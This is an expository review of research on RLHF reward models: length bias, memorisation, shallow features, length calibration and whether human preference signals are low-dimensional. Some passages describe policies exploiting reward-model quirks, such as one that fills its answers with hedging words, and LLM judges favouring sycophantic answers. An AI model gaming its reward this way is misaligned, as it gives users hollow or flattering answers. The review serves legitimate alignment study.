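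Comparing how strongly the labels and the reward model's scores correlate with length can't settle the question. WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, while the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with their length. Noisy labels can produce this pattern even if training works perfectly. If length were the only thing that influenced the annotators and the rest of their behaviour were random, the best possible reward model would depend on length alone. WebGPT's reward model doesn't depend on length alone, because its accuracy of 61.5% is well above what length can achieve. Experiments that change the data or the answers and measure the effect on the reward model are more informative.

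### Training on data that doesn't favour length

Singhal and colleagues first tried to stop answers from growing during PPO, for example with a stronger KL penalty or by leaving overlong answers out of the updates. In every run that worked, the policy's answers were still longer than the SFT model's. On WebGPT and Stack, subtracting a penalty for length stopped the reward from rising at all. This suggested that the preference for length came from the reward model, so they retrained the reward models on altered data in three ways:

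- **Balanced lengths.** They discarded pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost.
- **Random pairing.** They added 25% more pairs. Each one used a prompt's own rejected answer as the chosen answer and an answer to some other prompt as the rejected one.
- **Low-confidence pairs only.** They kept the roughly half of the data on which an ordinary reward model had no clear opinion.

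The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, with the correlation between its scores and length in brackets.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

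After balancing, the WebGPT model kept 23% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 60% on Stack and 77% on RLCD. Its accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs is only two standard errors above chance. Taken alone, this row suggests that WebGPT's labels contain little information besides length.

The random-pairing row suggests otherwise. Random pairing halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without lowering accuracy, so the reward model must have learned something else from the same human labels that predicted choices about as well. The added pairs contain no new human judgements and no direct information about length. They only train the model to prefer answers that respond to their prompts. How heavily a reward model relies on length therefore depends a good deal on how it is trained, even when the human choices stay the same.

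On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly fell after balancing. Perhaps other features of the better answers, such as detail, also go with length.

The policies trained on these reward models gave mixed results. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, against 257 for standard PPO and 203 for the SFT model. Stack's labels evidently contain a useful signal besides length, and a reward model with only 61.9% accuracy could pass it on to the policy. Random pairing won 58% of comparisons on Stack and roughly matched standard PPO on WebGPT with answers 40% shorter. On RLCD, both methods won only 44% of comparisons.

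### Which pairs does a reward model learn from?

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data to see where the preference for length comes from. From the second pass on, they recorded how much higher each chosen answer scored than the rejected one. For most pairs, this margin stayed close to zero, so the models had learned almost nothing about them.

They then grouped the pairs by margin and found that the share in which the longer answer was chosen rose steadily with the margin. The annotator had usually chosen the longer answer in pairs the model got confidently right, and had nearly always rejected it in pairs the model got confidently wrong, even though the model had been trained on the correct labels for those pairs several times.

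Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has an outsized influence on training. This probably isn't the full explanation, because in their low-confidence experiment the WebGPT model's correlation with length was still 0.67 without the easy pairs. Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, since reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than those with 7 billion.

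Label noise could explain why so many pairs taught the model nothing. Suppose a random fraction p of the labels are mistakes, and a predictor agrees with the annotators' true preferences with probability a. Its agreement with the labels is then

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2p)

If 30% of the test labels were mistakes, a reward model that was right about 80% of true preferences would score 62% on them. A rule that picks the longer answer and was right about 64% of true preferences would score about 56%. Both scores are close to the real WebGPT figures. Noise shrinks both advantages over guessing by the same factor, so it can't explain why the length rule's advantage is about half the reward model's.

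Noise in the training labels may matter more. A reward model can learn a simple pattern like length from a modest number of noisy examples, but subtler patterns probably require many more. The reward model would then be shallow even if careful annotators had chosen for deep reasons but made many mistakes.

Label noise doesn't determine how informative a preference dataset is, and even a clean dataset can be repetitive. Shen, Sharma and Qin's *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* therefore proposes separate metrics for scale, label noise and information content. Some apparent noise is real disagreement between people, which more careful labelling would not remove.

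### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues examined the learning process pair by pair. They asked how much better a reward model does on a pair when that pair is in its training data. Their measure, called counterfactual memorisation (CM), is

CM = E[ p(chosen beats rejected) | pair in training data ] − E[ p(chosen beats rejected) | pair held out ]

where p is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's choice, and E is an average over training runs. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, CM is 0.05, because the model could mostly work out the answer from other pairs. If they are 0.90 and 0.25, CM is 0.65, and the model got the pair right only by memorising it. A pair that the model always gets wrong also has a low CM, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed the two averages separately as well.

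They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM and another 25 on subsets of Community Alignment. Each user's pairs were in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. Splitting by user ensured that no reward model was tested on a person whose tastes it could have learned in training.

They then described every answer with 84 features. These covered length and complexity, emotion, politeness, sycophancy, signs that the model presents itself as human, the type of conversational move, and 16 behaviours from OpenAI's safety rules, such as refusing or adding a disclaimer. They added the datasets' metadata, including which model wrote the answer. A small neural network used the differences between the two answers to predict how well the reward models did on each pair. The table shows R², the proportion of the variation that the network explained on unseen pairs.

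| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the pair in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability with the pair held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A fairly short list of features therefore explains much of what the reward models got right and wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues draw three conclusions from how the features contributed.

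**Reward models memorise easy pairs.** The size of the user's preference strongly predicted the reward model's success on training pairs, but was a much weaker predictor on held-out pairs. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. Here it seems to have reduced its training loss by widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. In PRISM, the loss included the gap between the user's two ratings, so some of this effect was built in. But the pattern was similar in Community Alignment, whose loss had no explicit gap.

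**Reward models learn quirks of the dataset.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have recognised them by style. They ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, and did badly on unseen pairs where the user had chosen an answer from an unpopular model. Favouring answers from popular models reflects a real human preference, but it reveals little about why people liked those answers and doesn't help compare two answers from the same model.

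In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues treat the effect as an artefact of how the dataset was built. They found no difference in the users' English or choice of topics. This group's preferences may also really differ from other users', and the data can't separate the two explanations.

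**Reward models apply simple rules too widely.** In both datasets, features such as length and complexity affected predictions at least twice as strongly on held-out pairs as on training pairs. When users chose the shorter answer, the reward models usually had to memorise the exception, and the same happened with refusals in PRISM. In a sparse-autoencoder analysis, the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs tended to have very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word.

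The third finding bears most directly on whether the labels are shallow. People often chose a short answer or a refusal, so the labels contain plenty of evidence against "longer and more compliant is better". The reward models fitted these exceptions without learning when they apply. However, this doesn't prove that they missed a general rule. If a user picked a one-word answer by mistake or because of a personal quirk, even an ideal learner could only memorise that choice.

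The study has other limits. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and training updated only a small set of added weights. Training ran for three passes over the data, although accuracy was highest after one (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment). A smaller repeat with 3-billion-parameter models gave very similar results, but current reward models are often larger. Estimates for held-out pairs rest on only five runs each. The analysis shows which features are associated with success or failure, but doesn't establish that they cause it.

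### Do people share the reward models' tastes?

A more direct test is to show people and reward models the same pairs of answers, which differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing two rewrites keeps the effect of the feature separate from the effect of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

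The four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but the opposite signs matter more because they show that people, on average, mildly disliked features that the reward models favored.

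Structure was an exception. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. So the formatting preference discussed earlier may come largely from human taste. The reward models also didn't favor sycophantic answers more than people did. LLM judges chose those answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

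Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, it was the chosen one in 65.5% of cases. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. (The paper treats these labels as human, but the collection includes some pairs generated by language models.)

Jargon is the most revealing case. The training labels slightly favour answers that contain it, perhaps because technical language often comes with expert content. When the researchers added jargon to an answer without changing the content, people tended to reject the new version, while the reward models tended to favour it. The labels may have been sensible, but the reward model could learn little from the pairs about how to tell expertise from technical vocabulary.

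To correct this, the researchers added one of the five features to rejected answers and trained the reward models further on pairs that ranked the original chosen answer above the altered one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but only 3.4 on length. It rose by four to five points on structure and sycophancy, where the models had not been more biased than people to begin with. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so the models' bias toward jargon and vagueness had not been necessary for those scores.

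This comparison may make human annotators look better than they usually are. For at least four of the features, the raters had to explain each choice in writing, which probably made them more careful than someone voting casually on a website. Ordinary annotators may be more easily impressed by jargon. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were 100 pairs per feature, all in English and without any earlier conversation.

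### What remains once length is removed

If a reward model had learned only length, removing length from its scores would leave nothing useful. ODIN, a 2024 method, removes length during training by giving the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, so that a policy can train on the quality score alone.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, removed length from finished reward models without retraining them. They assume that a score is the sum of a quality term and a bias that depends only on length. A smooth curve through many scored answers gives m(l), the typical score of an answer of length l. For answers A and B, the corrected margin is

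[ r(A) − r(B) ] − [ m(length of A) − m(length of B) ]

Suppose A has 1,500 characters and scores 2.0, while B has 500 characters and scores 1.6. If typical scores at those lengths are 1.5 and 0.8, the corrected margin is 0.4 − 0.7, or −0.3. B now wins because it exceeds the typical score for its length by more than A does.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. These reward models had clearly learned a lot besides length, and relying on length mostly lowered their scores.

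That is nearly the opposite of the WebGPT result, where balancing removed most of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The different tests may partly explain this. WebGPT's held-out labels record which answers annotators chose, so if they liked longer ones, a model that ignores length must lose some accuracy. In many RewardBench pairs, one answer is better for reasons such as correctness or safety, so a preference for length is less likely to help.

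Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank the language models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Removing the effect of length from the rewards brought all eight rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's February 2024 ranking, which is based on human votes. For one reward model, FsfairX, the rank correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.97. Six of the eight rankings also moved closer to Arena's August ranking, which included more models. These Arena rankings had no correction for length, so the voters' preference for length seems to have been weaker than the reward models' bias toward it.

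Training with the corrected scores also produced better policies. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues took five answers that other researchers had sampled from the starting model, used FsfairX to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
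|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.9% (1,967) | 47.0% (1,521) |
| DPO with the original reward | 41.8% (2,404) | 62.8% (2,365) |
| DPO with length removed | 51.4% (1,867) | 69.5% (1,798) |

On Llama, the gain grew from 18 points to 27 while answers became slightly shorter than the starting model's. The win rate adjusts for length, which favors a method that removes length's influence. But average scores on eight other benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge, fell less than they did after training on the original reward.

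The correction assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, it removes some of the reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and include a setting for subtracting only part of the estimated bias.

### Evidence that reward models read content

Paraphrasing is another way to test whether a reward model responds only to the surface of an answer. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from people with specific needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those needs and one that avoided them. A second language model then rewrote every answer with different words and sentence structures but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

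So these reward models were not relying on particular phrases, but they could still have relied on features that a paraphrase tends to preserve, such as length. Simple classifiers that saw only style, such as the frequency of function words or the number and length of sentences, picked the right answer 61–65% of the time, while the reward models scored 58–67% on the paraphrased answers. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, which had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. Still, it means that the paraphrase test rules out only the crudest kind of shortcut.

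Human annotators rated the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. A reward model could therefore do fairly well by recognising general helpfulness, which depends on an answer's content but not on what the particular user wanted.

Benchmark results are stronger evidence. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Discretizing Reward Models* that the best reward models reach 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. No rule based on length or formatting comes close. Kim and Seo's full rule, for example, scored 59.5% on the original RewardBench. Some of the reward models' performance may come from familiarity with the prompts, since Verhoeven and colleagues note that scores fell markedly when the makers of RewardBench 2 filtered out prompts similar to those in common training sets.

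An accurate reward model can still have shallow preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues tested how reward models score two equally good answers. One prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, since Farah won the men's doubles. An early Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below its score for Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year.

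They measured this on the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts have several acceptable answers. They counted two scores as equal if the difference was at most 10% of the score range for that prompt.

| Reward model | Good answer scored above a bad one | Answers of equal quality scored as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

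The second column treats all the wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, which won't always be true. Even so, reward models that almost always separate right answers from wrong ones also give widely different scores to answers of equal quality.

These distinctions rarely lower a reward model's accuracy score, but a policy can learn from them. Once most of the policy's answers to a prompt are right, the remaining differences in reward are mainly between equally good answers, and these differences may depend on fame, tone or length. A reward model can therefore be good at evaluating content and still train a policy on superficial features.

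Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this with labels they controlled. In 80% of the training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the resulting reward model improved at following instructions at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Its answer to a riddle eventually had "possibly" in almost every sentence. When hedging pairs made up only 10% of the data, performance still declined, though less.

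The shallow signal in this experiment was in the labels, but only in a minority of them. Most of the damage came late in the policy's training. The researchers reduced this damage by grouping answers whose scores were too close to distinguish reliably and giving each group a single reward. They also tried the method with the four public reward models, on mathematics and instruction following. In 10 of 24 comparisons, the policies did better than with the original scores by more than one standard deviation, and in the other 14 there was no clear difference. The fine distinctions within each group had apparently added little of value to the training.

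## Is the signal in preference data low-dimensional?

If human choices depended on only a few features, a reward model that learned just those features would miss nothing, and we would expect simple rules to do well. Some researchers have concluded something close to this. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which turns preference pairs into written grading criteria, needed only 1.5% of a dataset and attributes this to the "low intrinsic dimensionality of human preference criteria". But "low-dimensional" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

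### Three meanings of low-dimensional

Calling the signal low-dimensional can mean that a few features of the answers are enough to predict one dataset's labels, or that annotators differ from one another in only a few ways. It can also mean that only a few directions matter in a reward model's internal representation, the vector of a few thousand numbers from which the model computes its score.

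Suppose three people judge answers by accuracy, warmth and brevity, and give these qualities the following weights.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Predicting their choices takes three features, but the people differ only in their taste for brevity. A conventional reward model trained on all their choices would learn a single set of weights close to Ben's, which is one direction in feature space. It would learn a single direction from any dataset, because its last step is always one weighted sum.

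### How few features predict the labels?

The most careful attempt to count features comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. Their method has five steps:

1. An OpenAI embedding model turns each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers subtract answer B's vector from answer A's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that rewrites each difference using a dictionary of 32 features, only about four of which are active for a given pair, and learns to reconstruct the original difference from them.
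3. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with large values and describes what separates the two answers. It does this five times with different examples.
4. A second language model reads each description and decides which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The correlation between these verdicts and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the best description, and discard the feature if the correlation is not significant.
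5. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the annotators' choices.

The regression for feature j is

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ( α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ )

where z_j is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β_j measures the feature's effect at a given difference in length. Values are positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does. With β_j at 0.5, a pair that is otherwise evenly balanced goes from a 50% to a 62% chance of A winning when z_j rises by one standard deviation.

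The first four steps find the measurable preferences without using the labels. These are the features on which the two answers differ often enough for a preference to show. The regression then finds the expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose.

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by predicting the labels from all 32 together. They compared the result with a regression on the full embeddings and a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the AUC on five datasets.

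| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.93 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.77 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 0.70 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 0.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 0.67 |

The paper's headline figure of 67% is the average of the five shares. Calculating the share from the average AUCs gives 65%. The individual shares vary widely, from nearly all of the reward model's advantage on Chatbot Arena to less than a third on HH-RLHF.

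Reducing the embeddings from 1,536 numbers to 32 features preserves a surprising 84% of their advantage over guessing. Dictionaries of 64 or 128 features did not predict the labels any better. An earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what the embeddings can predict.

Most of the missing third is lost before the autoencoder is involved. The full embeddings achieve only 77% of the reward model's advantage, so about two thirds of the shortfall comes from using embeddings at all. A fine-tuned reward model processes every word of the prompt and the answer, and may pick up details that a general summary of meaning leaves out. The experiment doesn't show whether the part of the signal lost by using embeddings is simple or complicated.

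On HH-RLHF, some of the missing signal depends on how the answer relates to the prompt. Adding terms for this relationship raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. This makes sense because the dataset has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts, and a direct answer may be good in one and bad in the other.

The features seem to reflect people's reasons. Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing, and a language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the features active for the same pair. At least one active feature matched in 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The high rate for inactive features suggests that many feature descriptions are broad enough to match by chance. About 40% of explanations matched no active feature, though people often explain their choices briefly or badly.

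The AUCs make the descriptions look more complete than they are. On average, about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity test, and the average correlation was only 0.33. The predictions use the features' numerical values, which can contain information that the descriptions miss. Saying that a short list of English phrases explains two thirds of the signal would therefore be too strong.

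### Do other short descriptions work as well?

An older approach is to choose the features in advance. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), a language model scores both answers in a pair on a fixed list of qualities, and a logistic regression on the score differences learns how much each quality matters. The resulting model is easy to interpret, but it can't reveal a preference for a quality that isn't on the list.

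*Dataset Featurization* (2025) generates the list of features automatically. Its features predicted preferences about as well as the same number of hand-picked ones, and a longer list did better. So the point at which adding features stops helping depends on how researchers find and measure them.

Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to compress preference data into a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices. The language model proposes principles from individual preference pairs, and the method then groups similar principles and keeps those that work best.

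For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues compared ten features from their own method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method had found something the other missed. The principles tended to be more general, such as answering the question directly and specifically. Counting significant features favours a method that produces many narrow ones, and doesn't show which list predicts the labels better overall.

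A short list of principles can be a misleading measure of dimension because, as with OpenAI's safety rules, a capable model has to apply it. "Gives accurate information" is one principle, but applying it to questions about tax, chemistry and medieval history takes a great deal of knowledge. The same objection applies to *Auto-Rubric*, where the number of criteria stops growing after a small sample of pairs.

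Rules that a short program can apply without a language model are a stricter test of whether the signal is low-dimensional. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, quantity of numbers, positive tone and certain phrases, plus lists of offensive or harmful words for HH-RLHF. They then used a statistical model to combine the rules' outputs. The table shows how often the length rule and the combination agreed with the original labels.

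| Dataset | Who judged | Length rule | All rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's overall scores | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | GPT-4 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The length figures leave out the 5–11% of pairs for which the length rule produced no preference, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the other rules seem to add almost nothing beyond length, partly because they overlap with it. For example, the vocabulary measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and this ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer.

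On HH-RLHF, the combined rules barely beat guessing. Their margin over chance is about 14% of UltraRM's, based on UltraRM's somewhat inflated score of 70.8% on the same dataset. Labels from the rules were useful only when human labels were scarce. Adding them to 14,472 human-labelled pairs never improved a reward model for HH-RLHF, and adding them to 2,895 raised its score by less than a point.

The two UltraFeedback rows draw on the same collection of answers and the same judge, but the length rule does ten points better with the averaged ratings. The method used to turn ratings into labels can therefore affect how simple the preferences look.

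### Do annotators differ in only a few ways?

If people's tastes vary along only a few directions, a developer could learn a new user's preferences from a handful of choices. This is the idea behind Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, who borrowed it from systems that predict how someone will rank items from other people's rankings. Person u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y)

where R(x, y) is a short list of scores that everyone shares and w_u is that person's weights on them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the earlier example, two shared scores would be enough, one with Ana's weights and one with Chloe's, since Ben's are halfway between them.

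Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward shared by everyone, although each person supplied fewer than four training examples on average. They also reported large gains on PersonalLLM, but its data are low-dimensional by construction because each simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores.

A formatting error in LoRe's released code invalidates its PRISM result, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Formatting both answers the same way cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. According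 to Eldagla and colleagues, correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the error affected the published numbers. The retest did not cover LoRe's smaller gain on Reddit summaries, where it scored 66.5% against 63.7% for a shared reward.

Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The model allows negative weights, so one person can like what another dislikes. On Community Alignment, it beat the original reward model by 3.0 percentage points. But setting every personal weight to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared weights. This was also true for people who had supplied at least 250 pairs. For newcomers, learning personal weights from five choices made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights alone. Personal weights didn't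 help on PRISM either.

The method can find personal differences when they are strong. When the researchers planted a preference in the PRISM data, making half the users like a quality and the other half dislike it, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But even in a synthetic population with very different tastes, the method matched only about half the users to their own preferences, so it could easily miss weaker differences in real data.

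Movva and colleagues found one such difference in Community Alignment by estimating each annotator's coefficient for one named feature at a time. People disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or lists. The coefficients for this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, almost twice that of any other feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning only this coefficient from 16 of a person's conversations improved the AUC by 1.1%. The gain is small, and a method that must search 4,096 numbers for any kind of personal taste could miss it.

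These results suggest that researchers can detect very few ways in which annotators differ, not that people mostly agree. An ordinary reward model is also badly suited to recording disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that pooled preferences can run in a circle. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers as follows:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
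- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

If three equal groups rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. By symmetry, a Bradley-Terry model would give all three answers the same score and predict a 50% chance for every pair, so the strong and consistent preferences within each group would look like noise.

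Conflicting preferences may push a reward model towards superficial features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when the developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. If the substantive preferences cancel out but a preference for formatting remains, the pooled data will look simpler than any one person's choices.

### How many directions does a reward model use?

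Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for the main directions inside a model's representation. They took about 550,000 preference pairs, subtracted each rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's, and applied principal component analysis to the differences. This technique finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward by itself.

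The first direction scored about the same on RewardBench as a conventionally trained reward, with 73.5% against 73.3% for one model and 86.9% against 86.2% for another. Most of the good directions among the first 100 came before the fortieth. When the researchers combined directions to suit a particular kind of preference, using more than 100 didn't improve the results further.

Principal component analysis hardly uses the preferences, so this result is weaker evidence for a few preference dimensions than it looks. If z is the difference between two answers' vectors, the analysis depends on the average of z·zᵀ. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z and leaves z·zᵀ unchanged. Once the researchers centre the data, the labels affect the directions only through the average difference. The directions therefore mostly describe how the answers vary, which is closer to a measurable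 preference than an expressed one. Both models were also already reward models, trained to separate good answers from bad, which makes the success of the first direction less surprising.

Random directions worked fairly well too. With one of the two models, Luo and colleagues combined 100 directions using five examples of each kind of preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. The principal directions reached 90.0% accuracy, random ones 84.8%, and the single trained reward 71.4%. Much of the gain evidently came from having many directions to choose from. The number of directions needed also varied by task. Ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few, while safety and difficult chat questions drew on many of the 100 fairly evenly.

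Two reward directions can be almost at right angles and still produce strongly correlated scores. On Community Alignment, the shared reward direction that Eldagla and colleagues learned had a cosine of 0.05 with the original reward model's direction, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75. This can happen when answers vary much more along some directions than others. For example, two rewards with weights (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.995) on three independent features have a cosine of 0.01. If the first feature has a variance of 400 and the others have a variance of 1, the correlation between the rewards is 4 / 4.99, or 0.80, because the first feature accounts for most of the variation in both.

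A representation can also merge ideas that people would keep apart. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write contrasting answers for eleven concepts and measured the direction that separated the answers for each concept. The effective rank of these directions, a measure that discounts overlap, was only about 3.5. "Safety" and "values" pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. This result describes one model's representation of one set of generated examples, and it doesn't mean that people who care about safety and people who care about values want the same thing.

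*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) builds a reward model by training a small network on top of 256 directions from a sparse autoencoder, half of them more often active in good answers and half in bad ones. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, it beat most reward models fine-tuned on the same examples in tests of truthfulness and safety, though 1,000 examples is very little for fine-tuning a large model. The result shows that a language model already represents qualities like truthfulness in a form that can be found with few labels. It is weak evidence of how many qualities people care about, because each reward model covered only one kind of judgement.

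Other sparse reward models use far more features. The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has too many for people to interpret by hand, including feature 58,353, for structured analytical content, and feature 60,427, for ethical considerations. Researchers choose the number of features when they design the model, so neither 32 nor 60,000 is a measure of how many distinct preferences people have.

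A single output score also doesn't mean that the rest of the network is simple. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested what reward models represent about several qualities, including harmlessness, and found that no model ranked high on all of them. One reward model averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the test, but the ordinary Llama chat model it was built from scored 75.2%, so most of the information came from the language model rather than the preference pairs.

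### Do few features mean that people value few things?

Even for the labels of a single dataset, where the evidence for low dimension is best, the count of features leaves out a lot. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how people weigh correctness, which may involve many features.

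They also trained a separate autoencoder for each of their seven datasets. Only the preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting predicted choices consistently across datasets. Most others were specific to one dataset, and some reversed from one dataset to another. The datasets averaged 18 distinct, well-described features each, so the combined list could exceed 100. Each dataset may need few features because it covers a narrow range of conversations.

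A feature that matters in few pairs also adds little to overall predictive accuracy. In the HH-RLHF experiment of Hauptvogel and colleagues, the rule against offensive words was the most accurate, at 60%, but it applied to only 1.3% of pairs. If the rule guessed at random on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 50.1%. Even a feature that decided every pair in which it appeared would add only one percentage point over guessing if it appeared in 2% of pairs. A summary of the main predictive features could therefore leave out something people care about intensely.

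The most basic limit is that a comparison between two answers gives no information about preferences for a quality they share equally. If every answer in a dataset is equally honest, the labels will show no preference for honesty, however much the annotators value it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tries to get around part of this problem by starting from the reasons for people's choices. Language models condense these reasons into named dimensions that automatic methods may have missed. But the reasons are also likely to concern how the two answers differ.

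PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the sampling of answers matters. Both projects asked participants to start conversations about values. The answers from PRISM's 21 models differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's single model had instructions to write answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers differ more in content, such as whether they suggest practical steps or a change of attitude. The annotators' choices can't have caused this contrast, because the autoencoder never uses them, but differences in the prompts the two groups wrote may have contributed.

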